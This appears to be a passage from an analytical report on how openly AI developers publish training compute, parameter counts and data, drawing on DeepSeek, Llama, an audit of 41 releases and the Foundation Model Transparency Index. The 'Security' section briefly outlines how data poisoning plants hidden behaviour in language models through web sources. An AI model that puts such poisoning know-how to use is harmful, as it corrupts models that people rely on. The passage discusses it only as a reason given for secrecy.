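In July 2024, Meta again published proportions for the training text of Llama 3.1, but by type of text: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual. Meta did not say where it had found the text, but it said much more than before about how it had cleaned it. Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1 full marks for data processing and none for data acquisition.

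Meta was much more open about compute. It stated a pretraining budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost four times the European threshold. Dividing that budget by 6 and by 405 billion parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens, in line with Meta's own count. The run took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to Willison (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). At the H100's peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that implies 35% utilisation, which is within Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%.

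Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, released in April 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). A developer can still give totals in a short model card, but Meta had used its earlier reports to explain how it gathered and filtered its text and how it ran the training.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to try both routes to its training compute. The company reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

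6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported using Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak arithmetic speed. At that peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 2.664 million hours could deliver at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The implied utilisation is 3.3 / 9.5, or about 35%.

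That peak is for calculations with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation is only about 17%. A utilisation figure doesn't mean much unless the developer says which peak it used.

A later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports a higher utilisation of 38.94% of the 16-bit peak, or 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Its figure is higher because it counts about 250 billion FLOP per token. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion, mostly because it leaves out attention. Multiplying 250 billion by 14.8 trillion tokens and dividing by the pretraining time gives 386 trillion FLOP per second, almost exactly the paper's figure.

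Zhao and colleagues also give a third value, 43.73%. Attention needs to relate each token only to earlier ones, but some engineers also count the computation for later ones, which raises the total. So the same run can have a utilisation of 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on what they count.

Training speed gives another check on the 2.664 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours.

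The agreement makes an honest mistake in the main figures very unlikely. It doesn't rule out deception, because every number came from DeepSeek. Fabricating the figures would have required keeping step times, daily throughput and utilisation consistent across two documents published five months apart, which is harder than inventing one total but still possible.

Meta's Llama 3.1 run used about 11.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek's by the rule of thumb, and about 11.6 times as many chip-hours. The two companies had no reason to coordinate. If either had greatly understated its compute while reporting its chip-hours honestly, it would have needed much better utilisation than the other.

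None of these checks reveals anything about the data's contents. DeepSeek called the 14.8 trillion tokens "high-quality and diverse", and Willison wrote that they were "not otherwise documented".

### DeepSeek's reports after V3

DeepSeek has kept publishing parameter and token counts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. The report also gives the learning rate, the batch size and the schedule for increasing sequence length during training. It describes the data only in broad categories, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and doesn't give their proportions.

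But the account of pretraining doesn't include chip-hours, so there is no second way to estimate the training compute. Islam and Zaman found that DeepSeek's documentation for V3 included the type and number of chips, that the documentation for V3.2 didn't, and that V4-Flash met none of their four criteria on compute.

For V4-Pro, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below the European threshold of 10^25. For V3, the same rule gave a figure about 11% below DeepSeek's own count. V4 processes long texts with less compute than V3, so the shortfall may be smaller, but pretraining alone would stay below the threshold only if the shortfall were under 3%. DeepSeek then used more compute to train a separate specialist model for each of several subjects and to teach the final model from all of them. V4-Pro is therefore probably above the threshold.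 DeepSeek could settle the question by publishing the FLOP per token, as it did for V3.

The September 2026 report on V4.1-Flash is a partial exception to the decline. DeepSeek explained that its web crawler had favoured pages that were mostly text, so it restarted the crawler from Common Crawl to find more images. It also gave the ratio of text-only to multimodal tokens as 7 to 1, so about 5.6 trillion of the 45 trillion tokens came from material combining text and images. The description of the training setup again omits chip-hours.

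An outsider estimating training compute for V4.1-Flash also has to choose between two active parameter counts. The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads in a prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. The larger count is presumably the right one, because the model has to predict every token in training. That count gives an estimate of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the smaller one would give.

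In V4's separate model card, DeepSeek (2026) states the parameter counts but not the number of tokens, and divides the pretraining data into "public" and "licensed". The card alone gives less information about V4's training than the GPT-3 paper gave about GPT-3's.

Without chip-hour figures, outsiders can't work out how efficiently DeepSeek now trains its models, and utilisation varies too much to guess. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, 18% once slow restarts are included, and 13.7% for a later stage with longer texts. Training V4-Pro on H800s would have taken about 8 million chip-hours at V3's utilisation of 35%, but 15 million at 18%.

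OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, which at 40% utilisation would imply an implausible 100 trillion tokens. At Beam's utilisation of 18–21%, the same hours imply 44–52 trillion, close to what DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. This is only suggestive, because Beam's developer used different chips.

### An audit of 41 releases

Islam and Zaman looked beyond Llama and DeepSeek in their October 2026 audit, examining 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is one release, or several models that the developer documented together. For 27 of the entries, the developers released little besides the weights. For the other 14, they also released training code and either the data or enough information to rebuild it.

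Each entry gets one point for each of the 24 criteria that its documentation meets. The criteria come from the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard of AI companies. Islam and Zaman applied them only to pretraining. Parameter count isn't one of the criteria, so the scores measure what developers said about data, compute and methods.

Scores ranged from 1 to 18, with a mean of 8.90 and a median of 6. The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 and none scored above 10, while the 14 fuller releases averaged 16.07 and none scored below 14. The gap between the groups is partly circular, because releasing code and data put an entry in the second group and also earned it points.

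Ten families had more than one entry, which allowed 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family. The score fell in 11 of them, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

| Family | Scores in order of release |
|---|---|
| Llama (1, 2, 3.1) | 10, 6, 8 |
| DeepSeek (LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash) | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
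| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 (from LLM360) | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |

Developers stopped meeting a criterion 38 times and began meeting one 28 times, but such changes can cancel out in the totals. OLMo 3, for example, scored the same as OLMo 2 because it gained three points (for web crawling, the subjects covered by the data, and hardware) and lost three, including the one for training compute.

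The overall decline depends heavily on two early cases. Llama 2 lost seven points and gained three, and Falcon 2 lost six and gained none. The other 22 comparisons contain 25 losses and 25 gains. The audit is therefore better evidence of declining openness at particular developers, above all DeepSeek, than among open-weight developers in general.

Developers of open-weight models usually still publish the number of training tokens. Thirty-seven of the 41 entries met the criterion for data size, and in the 24 comparisons only Gemma 3 stopped meeting it. But only 5 of those 37 also gave an adequate breakdown by language or subject. Only 19 of the 41 entries gave the type and number of chips, and across the comparisons developers dropped that information four times and added it three times. Outsiders therefore often can't check an open-weight model's token count against the hardware used to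 train it.

Only two entries, OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. Both belong to the group with released code and data, and none of the 27 open-weight entries qualified.

That result understates how much developers disclose, because partial figures score zero. To earn the point, a developer must state the total compute and explain how it measured or estimated it. Llama 3.1 scored zero although Meta published a total. DeepSeek-V3 got only one of the four points for compute, although its documentation provides everything needed for the check above. An outsider can certainly estimate compute reasonably well for more than two open models.

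There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6, collected the evidence and proposed the scores. Both researchers then checked all 984 judgments, but the second worked from the first's records instead of scoring the documents afresh, so there is no measure of how often two independent readers would agree.

Some judgments could plausibly have gone the other way. DeepSeek lost the point for stating whether the model derives from an earlier one with V4-Flash, but its model card lists "model dependencies" as "N/A". If that means there are none, V4-Flash arguably deserved the point, and its score would have matched V3.2's.

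A lost point also doesn't prove that a developer withdrew information. Islam and Zaman counted earlier information only if the newer documentation explicitly said it still applied, so a developer that kept the same practice but didn't describe it again would lose the point. They also scored the documentation available in 2026, and older models had had more time to accumulate it.

The selection of entries probably makes open-weight developers look more transparent than they are. Islam and Zaman describe the 41 entries as a selected sample, and they normally required each to have a technical report or research paper. The Llama sequence therefore stops at 3.1, and Meta's decision not to publish a report for Llama 4 doesn't count among the 11 falls.

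## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which Islam and Zaman took their criteria, scores AI companies out of 100 and covers both closed and open-weight models. A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes, and the term includes every large language model discussed so far. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published three editions, with average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025.

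A large part of both the sharp rise and the later sharp fall in these averages comes from changes to the index itself rather than changes in how open companies were. The results for individual indicators are more useful here because they show which companies publish the size, training data and compute of their main models.

### How the researchers score a company

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute. The model itself and its release account for 30, and the other 36 concern what happens after release, such as how people use the model and what the company forbids.

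For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked each of 23 companies for a report on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers wrote the reports for six others they thought too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). They counted only what the companies had published, not leaks or news reports. The index omits the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. One company declined because it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

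Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could object or add information, which raised the average score by 9.71 points and AI21's score by 19.

A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process. IBM, which came first with 95, wrote almost all its answers in the format of the researchers' examples. The researchers also judge only whether a company has published a figure in the required form, so a false figure would earn the same point as a true one.

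### What earns a point

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the full wording of the criteria. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which hosts the index.) These are the ones that matter most for size, data and compute:

| Indicator | What the company must publish |
|---|---|
| Data size | The amount of training data, broken down by type (text, images, audio) |
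| Language composition | The share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the text, and how the company identified languages |
| Domain composition | The shares of the main kinds of content, such as news, code and social media |
| Final-run compute | The total for all training stages, usually in FLOP, and how the company measured it |
| Compute including R&D | The same, with experiments added |
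| Training duration | Both the calendar time and the number of chip-hours |
| Hardware | Both the type and the number of chips |
| Basic model properties | Size, architecture, components, and types of input and output |

Most of these figures need only one significant digit. That is precise enough for many purposes, but a published total of 1 × 10^25 FLOP could be anything from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, so readers couldn't tell whether the model was above the European threshold.

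The index has no separate indicator for parameter count. A company earns the point for basic properties only if it publishes all five items (inputs, outputs, architecture, components and size), so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that it withheld the size. Google, which scored zero, described the inputs, outputs and architecture of Gemini 2.5 but not its components or size, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

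The index's rules about the form of a disclosure sometimes produce odd results. Meta reported using a total of 7.38 million chip-hours on H100s to pretrain two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta scored zero for final-run compute because it hadn't converted the chip-hours to FLOP, zero for duration because it hadn't given the calendar time, and zero for hardware because it hadn't given the number of chips.

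But an outsider can estimate training compute from chip-hours. Maverick's 2.38 million chip-hours come to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

AI21, an Israeli company, did earn the hardware point for its open-weight model Jamba 1.6. In its answers, published as Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, it said it had used about 1,500 processors, about 60% from Nvidia and the rest from Google. It didn't say for how long. It also gave the larger version's active parameter count, 94 billion, but not the number of training tokens. Both of the usual formulas for training compute are therefore missing an input, and Meta's disclosure is more useful to an outsider than AI21's, even though Meta didn't earn the point.

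The scoring is also sometimes lenient. Meta earned the point for data size by stating that it had pretrained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. The criterion requires a breakdown of these totals into text and images, which Meta didn't give.

### The 2025 results

The "Of 18" column in the table below adds up the points from three groups of indicators: five on the properties of the training data, nine on compute (including energy, carbon and water) and four on the model's design and running costs. Each of the other columns shows whether the company earned the point for one indicator. Some entries for chips and basic properties were deduced from the subtotals and counts that Wan and colleagues published.

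| Company and model | Total | Of 18 | Data size | Final-run compute | Chips | Basic properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
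| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | No | No | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | No | No | No | No |

A company's total score is a poor guide to what it publishes about size, data and compute. Anthropic scored 14 points more than DeepSeek overall, but DeepSeek disclosed its dataset size, chips, training time and detailed architecture, while Anthropic disclosed none of these. On the 18 most relevant indicators, Anthropic did no better than xAI, which tied for last place overall.

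Eight of the 13 models are closed. Of their developers, only Writer earned any of the four points in the right-hand columns. The other seven have total scores from 14 to 46, and they differ entirely because of points earned on other topics, such as risk testing and usage policies.

The few points that closed developers earned for compute don't help much in estimating how much was used. Amazon, Google and xAI each got one for disclosing that they provide their own computing. OpenAI earned one of the 34 points for what goes into a model, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. For o3, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to the questions on data size, data composition, compute, chips and training time.

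Even companies that state how much data they used rarely describe it. Only IBM and Writer earned more than one of the five points for data properties. AI21 said its text was 80% English and 20% "unknown", but got no credit because it didn't explain how its classifier worked.

Open-weight developers averaged 50 overall and closed developers 35, but high scores from IBM and AI21 raised the open-weight average considerably. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open-weight models are much more influential, averaged about 30, below the average for closed developers. On the 18 indicators that cover the figures a verifier needs, however, these three companies averaged 6.3, compared with 0.6 for the seven closed developers other than Writer.

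IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but IBM's model is small. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Both figures are below the few tens of millions of dollars that Anthropic gave for training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wan and colleagues compared their results with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that the developers whose models were thought to have used the most compute were the least transparent.

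Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford CRFM has partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not influence the scores. They published each company's answers with the reason for each score, so readers can check IBM's scores.

### Why the average rose in 2024

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used public information that researchers collected on ten companies. The second asked 19 companies to report on themselves, and 14 did. Both editions used the same 100 indicators.

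In these reports, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information accounted for about half of the points earned by AI21, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha. Several companies gave training compute in FLOP or described their hardware for the first time. Others earned points more easily, for example by clarifying that they had used no human labour to create training data.

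The public learned more as a result of the rise, but much of it happened because the researchers had asked for information, and the companies had made no lasting commitment to keep providing it. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists the training data for Jurassic-2, then AI21's flagship, as 1.2 trillion tokens, and cites the 2024 index as the source. AI21 also reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Outsiders could use these two figures to estimate that the model had about 83 billion active parameters, by dividing the compute by 6 and by the number of tokens.

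### How much of the 2025 fall is real

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67–75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

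The range for AI21's 2024 score follows from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports that the company's score fell by less than 10 points.

The average for these nine companies fell by 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the average for the whole index fell by 17. Roughly two thirds of the index's fall came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. They replaced five developers that must have averaged in the sixties in 2024, given that year's overall average of 58.

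The average score for the nine companies that stayed in the index fell only slightly, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset losses at all seven of the others. The median fell from 55 to 41, so the change in the average understates how much a typical company's score dropped.

It's harder to tell how many of those points represent information that the companies stopped publishing. The researchers rewrote most of the index for 2025, with 55 new indicators, 36 modified ones and only 9 unchanged. They made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point with a loose description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

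Some of the changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and they can sometimes earn a point by explaining why they can't answer. AI21 earned the point for payments to data suppliers by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules would show the net effect of these changes.

The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies' own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and those the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of that gap may exist because secretive companies are less willing to write reports. But companies can also disclose new information in their reports, whereas the researchers can use only public documents. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned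 any points.

Mistral's 37-point fall combines several of these effects. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral 7B earned it the point for open weights in 2024, but the 2025 edition covers Medium 3, which is closed. It also lost all 15 of its points for disclosing what goes into a model. Mistral did become less open, but the size of the fall depends partly on its decision not to write a report in 2025.

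The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 but not in 2025. The clearest case is AI21, which gave the number of training tokens and the compute for Jurassic-2 but neither for Jamba 1.6. AI21 wrote its own report in both years, so the change can't be due to researchers failing to find the information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025, which is a smaller loss because a provider's name doesn't help in estimating compute.

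Wan and colleagues also count Meta's hardware disclosure as a partial regression, because Meta gave the number of chips in 2024 (16,000 Nvidia A100s) but only the type and chip-hours in 2025. The 2025 answer is more useful for estimating compute, however. The stronger evidence of regression is that Meta lost points in every part of the index: 8 for what goes into the model, 13 for the model itself and 8 for what happens after release. Some of these points were for information it disclosed for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, including the stages of training and their objectives.

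These cases show that some companies withdrew information, but not how common withdrawal was, because Wan and colleagues present them as examples and don't count every gain and loss on the nine unchanged indicators. Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing criteria by applying one set to both old and new models, but they covered only releases with downloadable weights.

### What the index can show about frontier models

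The first edition came out seven months after OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, so the largest loss of information about closed frontier models happened before the index began. OpenAI already scored no points for these figures, so withholding them can't explain its fall from 49 to 35. Part of the fall came from other disclosures. For example, OpenAI described how it enforces its usage policies in much less detail for o3 than for GPT-4.

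For closed frontier models, the index is much better evidence that the figures are unpublished than that disclosure is declining. The developers of Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3 and o3 all had a chance to correct their scores of zero, so the researchers are unlikely to have overlooked a published figure.

The researchers score one flagship model per company, so the index can still leave out figures that a developer published for a different model. OpenAI, for example, got no credit for what it disclosed about its gpt-oss models.

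No 2026 edition had appeared by July 2026, when Stanford CRFM's website still presented the December 2025 results as the latest. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, has begun grading those summaries. The lab's *Muse Spark* gave Meta's summary for the model of that name 53.61% for transparency, a grade of C. That score isn't comparable with Meta's 31 in the index, because it measures how well Meta completed one document about data.

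## The reasons developers give for withholding the figures

In answers published on the Stanford CRFM website, OpenAI gave the index team no reason for withholding o3's figures, while Google explained several of its refusals for Gemini 2.5. Google cited competition, security and doubts about whether compute is a useful measure. OpenAI's chief scientist had given safety as another reason in 2023, and critics suspect that developers also fear copyright suits.

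These reasons apply to different figures. A good argument for hiding a list of websites may have no bearing on a parameter count.

### Competition

Google told Stanford CRFM that specific FLOP and parameter figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if the company also had to describe the model's architecture and training data. Google kept the model's cost secret because disclosing it could expose its research investments and product plans.

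Google is right about the combination. The rule of thumb links training compute, active parameters and training tokens, so anyone who has two can calculate the third, but that isn't a reason to withhold all three.

Suppose a developer published only a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the sample answer in the index's instructions. To work out the model's size, a rival would have to guess how many tokens the developer used per active parameter. If C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and r that ratio, then the number of tokens is rN and

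C = 6 × N × rN, so N = √(C / 6r).

The model has about 645 billion active parameters if it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 204 billion if it was trained on 200. The table also includes ratios calculated from other developers' published figures.

| Tokens per active parameter | Model with about this ratio | Implied active parameters | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 645 billion | 13 trillion |
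| 39 | Llama 3.1 405B | 465 billion | 18 trillion |
| 200 | – | 204 billion | 41 trillion |
| 400 | DeepSeek-V3 | 144 billion | 58 trillion |
| 2,800 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54 billion | 153 trillion |

The total alone therefore leaves a twelvefold range of sizes. A well-informed rival could narrow that range, since it knows roughly which ratios make sense for a flagship model and might well rule out 153 trillion tokens. It still couldn't tell the model's total parameter count. A model with 204 billion active parameters has 204 billion in total if it is dense, but about 6.7 trillion if it is as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Post-training adds more uncertainty. If 30% of the compute went to reinforcement learning, the estimate of 645 billion falls to 540 billion.

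A rival can learn something about cost and efficiency from a published compute figure. If a developer reports using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the rival can estimate that training took about 35 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $70 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the rival needed 10^26 FLOP to reach similar test scores, it would also know that the developer's methods were about twice as efficient as its own, though not what those methods were.

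A rival that knows the training compute learns much more if the developer also publishes the active parameter count. If that count is 204 billion, the rival can work out that the model was trained on about 41 trillion tokens, which gives it the ratio of tokens to parameters. Chinchilla showed that knowing this ratio can be very valuable. Details of the architecture would show the rival how many layers and experts to build, and a data summary would show it what kinds of text to collect. It would still lack the text itself, the filtering methods and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but it could skip many experiments.

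Google has a decent case for withholding the full set of figures but a weak one for withholding the compute total. It could have published the total and kept the rest secret, because the index scores compute and model size separately.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their huge investments in compute as a competitive advantage worth hiding, but they point out that this can't explain why IBM and Writer earned every point for compute. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because both companies build fairly cheap models and sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information before they take on a model's risks. DeepSeek is a better counterexample because it publishes the parameter counts, token counts and learning rates of its leading models, although a company that gives away its weights has less left to protect.

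xAI has taken the competition argument furthest. It sued in federal court to block a California law that requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents under the same law, which suggests that they could comply without giving away much. OpenAI's and Google's documents are also very vague.

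### Safety

The fullest defence of secrecy on safety grounds came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Vincent's interview with him, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, was published the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He called both of the company's reasons for secrecy, competition and safety, "self evident", but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected safety to become a more salient reason as models became powerful enough to make great harm easy.

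Sutskever gave an example in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a clip from the following month, of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including the paperwork, the building and the hiring of technicians. He thought it would be irresponsible to release such a model openly. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI's real reason for closing its models was financial, he replied that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was "in the competitive phase".

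Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company withheld GPT-4's details mainly for commercial reasons. His prediction about danger looks reasonable now. Models are far more capable, and in August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra over possible hacking capabilities. But that doesn't mean it is dangerous to publish the figures for parameter counts, training compute and training data.

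Most of his argument is about releasing the model itself. Anyone who downloads a dangerous model can use it, but someone who reads that its training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still need about 16,000 H100s for three months, and a good deal of expertise, to train a similar one.

Rival developers are the people who could use the figure, and the more serious safety worry is that disclosure speeds them up and leaves everyone less time to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's report. A well-chosen ratio of tokens to parameters could plausibly help rivals move faster. A compute total might too, if they concluded from it that a larger training run was worth the money, but it might also reassure a rival that had imagined a larger total.

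Vincent also cited critics of the decision. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car with no experience of snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's business reasons but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever granted that it would be good for more people to study the models, and noted that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

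Schmidt's objection is a good reason to describe the data, but a parameter count wouldn't help him much. Jess Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy, but said individual companies shouldn't decide and wanted independent third parties to have a larger role. Her point applies to every figure. Sutskever himself told Stanford eCorner that the case for openness is to prevent a few companies from concentrating power.

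Developers can also publish figures for safety reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 with loss curves and compute shares.

### Security

Google's security argument is mostly about data poisoning. An attacker plants text on web pages that a developer is likely to collect, hoping the model will learn harmful or hidden behaviour from it. Google told Stanford CRFM that detailed reports on its datasets could make such attacks easier, and could also help attackers reconstruct or infer the contents of the training data.

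To poison a model, an attacker has to choose a source, change it before the developer collects it, and get the change past the developer's filters. A list of sources helps with the first step. It comes too late to help an attacker poison the model it describes, but developers often reuse sources, so it could help an attacker target the next model. Some sources are easy to guess without a list, since many developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia.

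The risk of attackers targeting particular pages is a reasonable argument against publishing a detailed list of websites. It doesn't apply to the amount of data, because a figure of 40 trillion tokens doesn't identify any page to attack. Google gave no reason for withholding the data size or the mix of languages. It had published the token count and broad proportions by source for PaLM, and such general figures wouldn't help an attacker much.

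Google also cited "potential security vulnerabilities through reverse engineering" as a reason to withhold training compute, but didn't explain how an attacker could use a FLOP total to find a vulnerability. It gave security as its reason for not naming any outside organisation with direct access to its training data. Naming an organisation might make it a target for thieves, but wouldn't reveal what is in the dataset.

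The index gives companies a point for adequately explaining how they prevent people from stealing their models' weights, which sounds at least as sensitive as a token count. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point, including Google and Anthropic, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can give that level of detail with little or no loss of security.

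### Copyright

Developers don't usually mention copyright as a reason for secrecy, but a list of training sources could help an author or publisher sue them. Wan and colleagues consider current lawsuits an incentive to hide training data, and note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Anthropic's legal risk in that case came from where it had got its text, since the case concerned pirated copies of books.

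OpenAI's potential liability may be larger. Its main US cases began as separate suits, including one by the Authors Guild in September 2023 and another by The New York Times that December. By April 2025, a dozen similar cases were before one Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). In September 2026, the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, a use that needs no permission. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that it is, because their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them.

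The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). US law generally sets statutory damages of at least $750 for each eligible work, so if every work were eligible and OpenAI lost on all of them, the minimum would be about $8 billion. If the judge accepts the fair-use defence, OpenAI may owe little or nothing for training. Other suits continue separately. The news site Raw Story (2026) reported that an appeals court revived its own suit on December 4, 2026, after a lower court had dismissed it.

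Developers therefore have a strong incentive to hide their sources, but the evidence that this explains any particular company's silence is circumstantial.

Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one reason for withholding GPT-4's data. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. A cautious executive might have declined to answer whether or not OpenAI could rule it out, though a reader may still find the silence suspicious.

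The timing of the copyright suits doesn't show whether legal risk led OpenAI to withhold details of GPT-4's training data. The Authors Guild and The New York Times sued months after GPT-4's release, so their suits can't have caused the omission, but OpenAI could have anticipated them because artists and Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. OpenAI had also left its two book collections unidentified in the GPT-3 paper in 2020, when it was still publishing almost everything else.

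Copyright is a poor explanation for the missing parameter counts and compute totals, since neither would help a plaintiff show that a developer had copied a particular book, and a token count wouldn't help much either. Developers even admit in general terms that they may have used protected material, which is far less damaging than a list of titles would be. Shen and colleagues quote Google's statement under the California law, which says that its datasets may include material subject to copyright.

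Secrecy also protects developers less once they have been sued. Shen and colleagues mention a US court ruling, in a suit against OpenAI, that let data owners inspect training data for unauthorised use. Withholding the sources may still prevent suits by people who never find out that a developer used their work.

### Do the figures still say anything about capability?

Google gave Stanford CRFM another reason for withholding its total compute, including the compute used for research and experiments. It said cumulative compute may be "an increasingly flawed proxy" for a model's capabilities or risks, because developers keep finding more efficient methods.

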